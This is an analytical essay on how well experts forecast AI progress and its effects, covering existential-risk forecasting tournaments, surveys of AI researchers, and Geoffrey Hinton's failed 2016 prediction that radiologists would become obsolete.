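In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau compared groups of experts who usually judge well, such as weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters, with groups who usually don't, such as clinical psychologists, stockbrokers and parole officers. He attributed the difference more to the tasks than to the people. Experts do well when they judge things instead of human behaviour, when similar cases recur, and when they soon learn whether they were right.

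Daniel Kahneman, known for his work on errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who admired the intuition of firefighters, had expected to disagree about expert intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they both concluded that it is reliable only under two conditions. The environment must have stable regularities, so that what the expert notices indicates what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Confidence doesn't substitute for these conditions, because people can feel just as sure when neither holds.

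A machine-learning researcher gets this kind of feedback when deciding how to train a model, because experiments often give results within days. Forecasts of what the best systems will do in five years are also about capability, but the researcher may have made only a handful of them, and training methods may have changed before the answers came in. Researchers get even less feedback on questions of response and outcome. An AI researcher may go through an entire career without predicting how a government will react to an emergency and then finding out whether the prediction was right.

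Kahneman and Klein also describe "fractionated" expertise, meaning that professionals are skilled at some of their tasks but not others and can't easily tell where their skill ends. So the pioneers could trespass without leaving computer science. Someone with excellent intuition about neural networks may have only ordinary intuition about how quickly an industry will improve them.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

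In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran a tournament to find out whether specialists and superforecasters could agree about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* lists 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters with good records in Tetlock's earlier tournaments and 89 of them experts. The experts mostly came from universities, research laboratories and think tanks, and worked on AI, nuclear weapons, climate change or biological threats.

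The organisers wanted participants to debate their forecasts as well as submit them. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made their own forecasts, then joined online groups made up of either experts or superforecasters. In the later stages, the organisers mixed experts and superforecasters together. There were 59 questions, many with several parts, and participants gave written reasons for their forecasts.

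The organisers needed other incentives for forecasts of human extinction because nobody would be alive to collect a prize if it happened. They paid participants for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030, and for arguments that persuaded others. On some questions, they also rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. Those who did this well tended to give lower estimates of every risk, but their accuracy may reflect only how well they knew their fellow forecasters.

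In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with one of the organisers, Karger explains that a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Extinction meant a population below 5,000. These were the median forecasts for the period up to 2100:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
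|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The experts in the first two rows specialized in AI. The last two rows, which come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, include experts on all the subjects. The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war.

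Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely on questions where they would not soon be proved wrong. Consistent with this explanation, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

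The result is discouraging for Ballantyne's idea of an easement, which relies on criticism from colleagues in another field. But the criticism may not have been very good. In comments on the announcement, several participants complained about slow written threads with about a dozen people they knew mainly as usernames. One waited more than a week for replies and by then had forgotten the question. Two colleagues who check each other's work over lunch would have a much better chance of changing each other's minds.

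Only part of the disagreement was about whether very capable AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could cheaply replace all human labour, would exist by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose to 1%, and that of the twenty or so AI experts who answered rose to 6%. The remaining sixfold difference was about how the AI would behave, how people would respond and what the outcome would be.

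### Who the tournament's experts were

The tournament's AI experts were not a sample of people who build AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, as Scott Alexander quotes him in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. McCluskey met only a small fraction of the participants, so he may have missed some. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the specialists he dealt with.

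The experts were also an unusual group of specialists. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have had strong feelings about the subject. McCluskey found that many superforecasters thought recent progress in AI was hype and wouldn't look closely enough to see why he disagreed. The organisers finished collecting forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

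The effect of question wording is also a reason to doubt everyone's small estimates. When the organisers asked members of the public for the odds of extinction, such as one in a thousand, instead of a percentage, the answers were roughly a million times lower. An employee of the institute thought the wording would affect experts and superforecasters less, which seems likely. But even an effect a thousand times weaker would be much larger than the difference between 3% and 0.38%.

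*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the institute's second attempt, in 2023, with a smaller group of 22 people chosen for their disagreement. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups searched together for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found would, on average, narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one.

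The sceptics and the concerned group agreed much more about the very long run. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI within the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or in well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. So the sceptics also saw a real risk, but they mostly expected trouble to come later and to leave people more time to react.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

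By late 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions and sub-questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
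|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters on all four, but they were still badly wrong about the Olympiad. Their Brier score on that question was (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84, compared with (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95 for the superforecasters, where 1 is the worst possible score.

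On climate technology, by contrast, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. Specialists may tend to expect fast progress in whatever they study, which would explain why they did better on AI and worse on climate technology. In that case, the AI specialists did better partly because their field happened to advance quickly, though they may also have known something that the superforecasters didn't.

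Across all the scored questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own subject were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. As in Tetlock's earlier study, individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple rules predicting either no change or a continuation of the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still didn't beat predicting that the trend would continue.

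Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, tracked forecasts of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. Steinhardt's own predictions and those of the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated, while superforecasters at the company Hypermind made the largest errors. In the second year, the machine-learning researchers improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

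This is the best evidence that skill in machine learning helps with forecasts of capability, and it fits what Kahneman and Klein would expect, because the researchers improved after getting clear feedback within a year. It also suggests that the superforecasters' skill didn't transfer fully to a technical subject. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI system built to make forecasts, draws the same general lesson from earlier research and adds that subject experts are often poor forecasters in their own area. But Steinhardt's contest was small, and it covered test scores, which are weak evidence about jobs or wars.

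### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a larger and more regular survey that includes many more people from the AI field. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists answers from 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Fifty-eight superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered the same questions.

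The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of the four kinds of expert, although each kind knows a different part of the problem. This gives little support to computer scientists who think economists don't understand how powerful AI will be, or to economists who think computer scientists are carried away by their own inventions. Individual experts do disagree a great deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty.

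The panel has already underestimated progress in AI. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best system would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. One reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of the fifteen problems, and that earlier systems had together already solved three. The forecast was still far too low, but the jump in ability was smaller than the percentages suggest.

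The same thing nearly happened again in the spring of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, as the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports.

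People who warn about AI could fairly cite these misses against anyone who relies on the panel's slower forecasts of capability. In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, using a demanding definition. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050. That date is probably too late if the panel keeps underestimating progress. But the misses don't show that the most dramatic forecasts are right. Murphy and colleagues found that most of the panel's predictions fell far short of what the heads of AI companies say about imminent superintelligence, and actual progress could easily fall between the two.

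The median expert considers a catastrophe caused by AI more likely if progress is rapid, but still unlikely. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid enough for AI to match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

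The panel thought smaller disasters were more likely. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. They most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure as causes. These forecasts show that people can take AI disasters seriously without expecting extinction, though none of the forecasts has reached its deadline.

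### What AI researchers believe, and what they have read

Surveys reach many more AI researchers than tournaments do, but nobody scores the answers for accuracy. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Other AI researchers therefore give figures similar to Hinton's, though many give much lower ones.

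The same survey gives a good reason not to rely on the numbers. When Grace and her colleagues asked when machines would outperform people at every task, the combined answers gave an even chance of this by 2047. When they asked about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the answers should have been close. Perhaps the word "occupation" made the researchers surveyed think of employers and customers, about whom they know less, or perhaps they hadn't thought about either question for long.

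In a smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) asked 111 respondents, most of them academic researchers in machine learning, how well they knew certain ideas in AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running. This idea is behind much of the worry about how AI systems will behave, including Hinton's.

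Only 21% of the researchers surveyed said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Even for the alignment problem, the basic problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, 33% knew little more than the name, if that. But all the respondents knew at least something about machine-learning algorithms. Many of these researchers would therefore be trespassing if they confidently predicted how advanced AI will behave.

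Field also found that people who knew the ideas better were less likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated. The correlation was weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Some scepticism may come from not having read the research, as he suggests, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about AI safety. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came from a single fellowship programme, which also paid for the survey, and they would tend both to know the terms and to be worried about the risks.

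Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, so the percentages are rough. There was ignorance on both sides, since the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning. Field also gave each participant a short text to read. Participants found Russell's text the most convincing, but none of the texts changed their opinions by a statistically significant amount.

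The survey is weak evidence about the four scientists, who have all argued about these ideas in public. It is more relevant when somebody defends one of the four by saying that "AI researchers agree", because many of those researchers know almost nothing about the arguments in dispute, even though they know a great deal about training neural networks.

### Whether the four scientists have a record

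Only Steinhardt's contest and the expert panel have compared forecasts by a clearly identified group of AI builders with what happened, and those forecasts were mainly about AI capabilities. Tetlock's early studies covered political experts, and the persuasion tournament's AI specialists may have included few people who had trained a large model. No published study has scored AI builders as a group on forecasts about jobs, treaties or disasters.

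None of the four scientists has a published set of scored forecasts either. They have made many predictions in interviews and essays, but seldom in a form that anyone could score. Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists had a date, but one forecast can't show whether a person is calibrated. His estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction and LeCun's figure of below 1%, which Field cites, are numerical, but neither is precise enough about how and when for anyone to learn much about its accuracy in the next few years.

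Nobody has measured how well AI pioneers forecast, so we can't conclude that they do it badly. Until somebody does, it is reasonable to assume that they are modestly better than other well-informed people at predicting what AI systems will be able to do, but have no particular advantage in predicting how societies will react. Any of them could make their forecasting measurable by publishing, say, fifty dated probabilities about benchmark scores, new laws and hiring in particular occupations, and letting someone else score them.

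Even an excellent forecasting score would not show who is right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the tournament questions that have come due and how large a risk they saw from AI or anything else by 2100. The next questions come due in 2030. They include the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, so there will then be scores on at least one subject that newspapers ask the pioneers about.

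## Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists

In November 2016, Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought software would soon interpret X-rays and other medical images better than radiologists could. He expected this within five years, or perhaps ten, and the ten years ended in November 2026. His forecast is one of the few by any of the four scientists about AI's effect on society that we can already check.

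### Three claims in one statement

Hinton made the forecast at a conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, according to Data Skeptic, a podcast about data science. Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, gives the month. The fullest quotation is on MRIquestions, a teaching website about medical scanning. Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff "but hasn't yet looked down". He called it "just completely obvious" that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, would do better than radiologists within five years, because it would get much more experience. He added that it might take ten years, but "we've got plenty of radiologists already".

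Hinton made the forecast more than once, so he wasn't simply carried away on stage. *AI versus MD* (Mukherjee, 2017) quotes him repeating it in an interview the following year. He mentioned that he had also made it at a hospital, where "it did not go down too well".

The statement contains three claims. The first, about capability, is that software would read medical images better than radiologists. The second, which the coyote comparison makes clear, is that radiologists would lose their jobs. That depends on how hospitals, regulators, insurers and patients respond once the software exists. The third is advice to stop training radiologists, which depends on the first two claims and on how many radiologists a country needs.

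### Whether software reads scans better

Software overtook radiologists on narrow tests sooner than Hinton had predicted. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa describes CheXNet, a 2017 model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. It detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Companies have since released models that beat radiologists on benchmark tests for hundreds of diseases. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine.

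The same software often does worse in hospitals. Mousa reports that accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that did not supply the training data. Developers also tend to train models on clear images with an undisputed diagnosis, which are the cases doctors already handle best. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

Most of these models also detect only one thing. In *Premature Autopsy*, Wachter describes a radiologist who watched a demonstration of software for detecting broken arms. The software found a fracture in one forearm bone but missed another an inch away because the company hadn't trained it on the second bone. A radiologist has to notice both fractures and anything else wrong in the image.

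Even accurate software doesn't necessarily make doctors more accurate. American clinics adopted an earlier kind of computer aid for reading mammograms after it had done well in trials. A later study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that doctors in the seven clinics using the software performed 20% more biopsies but detected no more cancer. In a 2004 experiment that Mousa also describes, specialists who saw the computer's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while another group reading the same films without prompts found 68%. Many in the first group seem to have assumed that a film without a prompt showed no cancer.

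Newer software has done better. Wachter describes a Swedish trial, published in 2023, that randomly assigned about 80,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI. If the AI flagged nothing suspicious, one radiologist checked the mammogram instead of two. Reading with AI found 20% more cancers and reduced the radiologists' work by 44%. This is strong evidence that AI helps with screening, but a radiologist still looked at every image.

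Developers are also working on models that read a whole scan instead of searching for one disease. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* describes a test on 237,905 scans that radiologists had already read. The company says its models' draft reports had no more serious errors than the radiologists' originals, and that the models found many problems the radiologists had missed. But these are the company's own claims about an experimental product. SimonMed (2026), a chain of imaging centres, reports that a similar model caught 62.6% of lung nodules on its patients' X-rays, and 80.8% after further training on the chain's own scans. So moving a model from one hospital to another is still difficult.

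A comment in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* proposed a fair test in advance, which was whether deep learning could completely replace radiologists by November 2026, leaving aside laws that require a doctor. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, as saying that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now, and then disputes it. Even Katz's claim falls short of the test, which requires replacing all of them. Hinton's forecast came true within five years for some narrow tasks. After ten years, it is still wrong about reading scans in general, though that may change soon.

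### What happened to the jobs

The claim about jobs has failed by every measure available. An economist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) for *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* said the number of active radiologists in the United States had grown by about 10% in ten years. For *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, Lohr (2025) visited the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system that took Hinton's warning seriously enough to set up a group to study it. The clinic's radiology department now has an AI team of 40 people and many more radiologists than before. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the official projection in *Physicians and Surgeons*.

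| Measure (United States) | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists at the Mayo Clinic | More than 400 in 2025, up 55% since the forecast | Lohr |
| Average pay | $520,000 in 2025, up 48% since 2015 | Mousa |
| Open job postings | 7,469 in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for over 60 days | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Training places offered | 1,208 in 2025, a record | Mousa |
| Projected employment | 28,700 in 2025, rising to 29,600 in 2035 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

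The number of radiologists is a poor test of Hinton's forecast by itself, because it depends on how many training places there are. If hospitals needed fewer radiologists, pay and vacancies would probably fall first, but both indicate a shortage.

Estimates of radiologists' pay in 2025 range from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' median of $420,860 to an average of $571,000 in a survey by the medical website Medscape. The table's figure of 28,700 radiologists doesn't establish a decline from the Bureau's May 2023 estimate of 31,960. The two figures come from different statistical series, and the earlier one had a standard error of 5.2%, so its 95% range runs from about 28,700 to 35,200.

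The Bureau expects the number of radiologists to grow by 3% from 2025 to 2035, the same rate as employment in general and slightly slower than doctors as a whole. Stempniak reports in *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* that the American College of Radiology forecasts faster growth, 26% over 30 years. That is about 8% a decade. These are also forecasts, and the people who made them may know less than Hinton about what software will be able to do in 2035.

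*Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) adds that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer radiologic technologists than a labour market of its size would normally have. Technologists operate the scanners and don't interpret the images, so this shortage shows strong demand for scans but is weak evidence about Hinton's forecast.

### Why automating a task did not remove the job

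A forecast that machines will be able to do a task supports a forecast about the job only if the task makes up most of the job, the law lets a machine do it alone, someone accepts the blame for mistakes, and demand for the task doesn't grow. Mousa's analysis shows that none of these conditions held in radiology.

A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that radiologists spent 36% of their time reading scans. They spent the rest supervising examinations, advising other doctors, teaching, and deciding which scans to do and how. If software speeds up reading, they can do more of this other work.

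Radiologists may also have more scans to read. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans, which combine X-rays from many angles. Mousa reports that hospitals laid off no radiologists. Doctors ordered more scans because results came back sooner. Imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Economists call demand elastic when a fall in price, or here in waiting time, leads people to buy much more.

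Some arithmetic shows how these two effects combine. Suppose reading takes up a share *s* of radiologists' time, AI saves a fraction *r* of that time, and the number of scans grows by *g*. If the other work grows in step with the scans, then hospitals need

(1 + g) × (1 − s × r)

times as many radiologists as before. With *s* at 0.36 and AI halving the reading time, the second factor is 0.82, so a 22% rise in scans is enough to keep everyone employed. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. If AI did all the reading, scans would have to increase by 56%.

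The result depends heavily on *s*. One of Mousa's readers objects that the 2012 study covered only hospital staff, while many radiologists now work remotely and do almost nothing but read scans. For them *s* is close to 1, and if AI could do all the reading, no increase in the number of scans would save their jobs.

The law is another obstacle. The FDA requires much stronger evidence for software that works alone than for software that assists a doctor. One of the few products it allows to work alone, IDx-DR, checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. It may examine only adults who haven't already been diagnosed with that damage, and it must stop and refer the patient to a specialist if the photographs are poor. A company that retrains its model needs a new approval. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician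 does the final reading, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

Hospitals also have to consider who pays for mistakes. Errors in diagnosis account for about a third of American malpractice payouts. A fault in widely used software could harm thousands of patients before anyone notices, many more than a careless radiologist would. Many insurers therefore cover only readings that a doctor has reviewed, and one sells a policy with an "Absolute AI Exclusion". A hospital that let software sign its reports might have to pay the damages itself.

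It is hard to tell how much each obstacle matters. Mousa's reader thinks the rules on approval and payment matter far more than growing demand, and expects workers without that protection, such as programmers, to fare differently. Mousa also gives a counterexample from Facebook, where machines make 94% of the decisions about which posts to remove. A change in the law could quickly take away radiologists' work if regulation is the main reason they still have it, but they are safer if the main reason is their other duties.

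### The advice to stop training

Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was the riskiest part of his statement, because a mistake would take years to repair. A trainee explained in The New Republic in 2024 that an American radiologist needs four years of medical school, a year of general medicine, four years of radiology and usually a year or two of further specialization. If hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2017, the first missing group would have started work between 2022 and 2024. The trainee wrote that by 2024 the country had its largest shortage of radiologists ever.

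Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists made some sense. The training takes years, so people starting it need to know what the job will be like when they finish. If he had been right about both the software and the jobs, waiting for proof would have led many people to waste years of training. But his remark that there were already "plenty of radiologists" was a claim about the supply of doctors, which he couldn't judge from his knowledge of machine learning.

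Training also matters as long as doctors have to check the software. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, argues that radiologists can't safely hand over a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. The trainee in The New Republic similarly says that easy scans become easy only after someone has read thousands of them.

Some writers say that Hinton frightened students away from radiology. Wachter claims that graduates of American medical schools filled only 41% of the training places in 2020 because students thought the career too risky, and that the number choosing it had nearly doubled by 2024. He gives no source for the 41% and no figure from before 2016, so we can't tell whether the share fell after Hinton spoke, let alone why. The other places may also have been filled, since graduates of foreign schools can take them. The trainee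 knows "at least a few people" who chose other careers because of such predictions. The forecast probably deterred some students, but this evidence doesn't show that it made the shortage worse.

### Prediction and prescription

Joshua Gans, an economist, was at the conference and found Hinton's argument compelling at the time. He now thinks the prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task was within Hinton's expertise, but the call to stop training radiologists depended on many things outside it. Gans thinks scientists often extend what they know into calls for action that they don't fully understand.

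Separating prediction from prescription is helpful, but it leaves out Hinton's claim that radiologists would lose their jobs, which was a prediction and still outside his field. Even his prediction about reading scans was only partly within it. A radiologist told Wachter that the people making such forecasts understood computer vision "but didn't really understand radiology". Someone can know how well a network can learn from labelled images without knowing how many rare diseases have enough labelled images to learn from.

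Gans's own change of mind supports Ballantyne's view that what matters is the evidence a person has. After the conference, he and his co-authors studied radiologists' work as research for their book *Prediction Machines*. They concluded that people would still have five roles in medical imaging, at least in the short and medium term, including choosing the image and sometimes overruling the machine. They left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill these roles. According to Gans, neither Bengio nor Rich Sutton, another leading AI researcher, challenged Hinton on stage. They shared Hinton's expertise, so their silence did not help verify what he said about hospitals.

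Doctors could make the same mistake. Medical Brief's *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input* (2025) recalls that Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and health policy commentator, said in 2017 that machine learning would soon put radiologists out of work. Emanuel knew far more about medicine than Hinton did, but he wasn't a radiologist either.

Gans also compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. A canary may die from something other than gas, but if it lives, the air is probably safe. Radiologists' work seemed especially easy to automate, so he takes their survival as a reason to worry less about other jobs. The comparison works only if other workers face similar conditions. Radiologists have licensing and payment rules that most workers lack, so their survival is weaker evidence than Gans suggests.

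### What Hinton has conceded

In 2025 Hinton told Lohr by email that he had spoken too broadly and hadn't made clear that he meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected that a radiologist and AI together would interpret most medical images within a few years.

Hinton was right about the direction of the technology. Software has become much better at reading images, and radiologists increasingly use it. But it's hard to believe that he was speaking only about image analysis, because he compared radiologists themselves to the coyote and his advice was about people's careers. Employment of radiologists has so far moved in the opposite direction from his prediction.

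He was more candid a year later. In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), a recorded interview, he called the forecast "a bad prediction". He said he had overlooked that cheaper readings would lead to more scans, and he hadn't known enough about what radiologists do. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who didn't much like people and had taken a job that consisted only of interpreting scans.

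This comes close to an admission of epistemic trespassing in Ballantyne's sense. Hinton had been confident about a whole profession based on one unusual member. He could have corrected the mistake by asking a few radiologists to describe their week. He had even spoken at a hospital, where the audience disliked the forecast. Their objections may have sounded self-interested, and perhaps some were, but the people making them also knew what the job involved.

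Hinton has also changed his dates. In 2023, according to The New Republic, he said deep learning would need another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists, or until 2033 to 2038. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he said he was off by about a factor of three, which would turn his original five years into fifteen and move the date to 2031. Wachter suspects that the job losses will eventually come, but over several decades. None of these revisions is unreasonable, but "wrong on timing" is a generous description of an error that may turn out to be that large, because timing is what matters most to a student choosing a career.

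Hinton still expects AI to eventually read nearly all scans, with radiologists consulted only on a few difficult ones. When the Big Technology interviewer asked whether there would then be more or fewer radiologists than today, he replied, "I don't know for sure."

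## The 2026 dispute over who can forecast job losses

Hinton says he doesn't know whether there will be more radiologists or fewer, yet he expects AI to cause mass unemployment across the economy. LeCun thinks no AI scientist, including Hinton, is the right person to ask. On 18 April 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Yann LeCun’s Labor Market Warning* (2026), he attacked a forecast by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* (2026) quotes the post, in which LeCun told readers not to listen on this topic to Amodei, OpenAI head Sam Altman, Bengio, Hinton "or me". He said they should listen to economists who had spent their careers studying it.

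Two days later, LeCun (2026) wrote that he loved Geoff Hinton, but that Hinton understood even less than Amodei about technology and the labour market. This time he named five people to trust: Philippe Aghion, Daron Acemoglu, Erik Brynjolfsson, Andrew McAfee and David Autor.

LeCun's rule is close to Ballantyne's principle, except that it sorts people by profession rather than by evidence and skill. Profession is a rough guide. McAfee, who is on LeCun's own list, is a management scholar with a doctorate from Harvard Business School, and he belongs there because of what he has studied.

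Reports differ on the forecast that started the dispute. Business Today reports it as the loss of nearly half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, but refers to half of all tech jobs in its opening paragraph. In May 2025 Amodei had also said that unemployment might reach 10% to 20%. An unemployment rate of 20% is different from the loss of 20% of today's jobs. American employers lay off or dismiss about 20 million people in an ordinary year, and unemployment stays low because most of them find other work.

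### Hinton on mass unemployment

In September 2025, Hinton told the *Financial Times* that AI would greatly increase both unemployment and profits (Ma, *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment*, 2025). He blamed the capitalist system and expected AI to make "a few people much richer and most people poorer" (Fortune, 2025). For 2026, he made the narrower forecast that AI would have the capability to replace many more jobs. Low unemployment would not refute this, because firms may be slow to adopt the technology.

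Hinton's main argument for expecting mass unemployment is financial. In a discussion with Senator Bernie Sanders in November 2025, he said technology companies were investing roughly a trillion dollars in data centres and chips, and would have to earn much of it back by selling AI that does workers' jobs more cheaply. Fore (2026) reports this in *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right*, and Ma (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments*, reports him making the same argument elsewhere.

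The spending shows what the companies hope for, but they could be wrong. The economist Jared Bernstein looked at similar figures in November 2026 and thought an investment bubble was probable. According to International Business Times UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*, he put the industry's revenue at just under $300 billion and said it would need $2 trillion to $3 trillion to justify the investment. Hinton infers from the investment that machines will replace workers, whereas Bernstein sees a good chance that investors will lose their money. Knowing how neural networks learn doesn't help much in choosing between these views.

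Hinton accepts that AI will create some jobs but expects it to destroy far more. He told Sanders that forecasting AI is like driving in fog: we can see clearly for a year or two, but have no idea what will happen in ten years. If he means that, his confidence about unemployment should apply only to the next couple of years.

Hinton's reasoning has improved since his radiology forecast. In the Big Technology interview, he argued that demand is elastic for health care but not for call centres, since people won't complain about their bills more often just because complaining gets easier. He expects AI to replace everyone who answers such calls. The interviewer replied that companies using AI for simple requests now let their staff spend longer on difficult ones.

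Hinton uses the right economic concept but offers no data. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant, and found that the agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour, with the least experienced gaining the most. In that study an early model helped people do their jobs, so Hinton could still be right about what happens when AI answers the calls itself.

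### Whether LeCun keeps his own rule

LeCun made his own claims about labour economics just after asking people to listen to economists on the subject instead of him. When readers disagreed with his first post, he told them that technological progress had never caused long-term mass unemployment and that AI was no different. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Dario Is Wrong* also reports that he thought AI was a convenient scapegoat for recent layoffs and that uncertainty about international trade probably mattered more.

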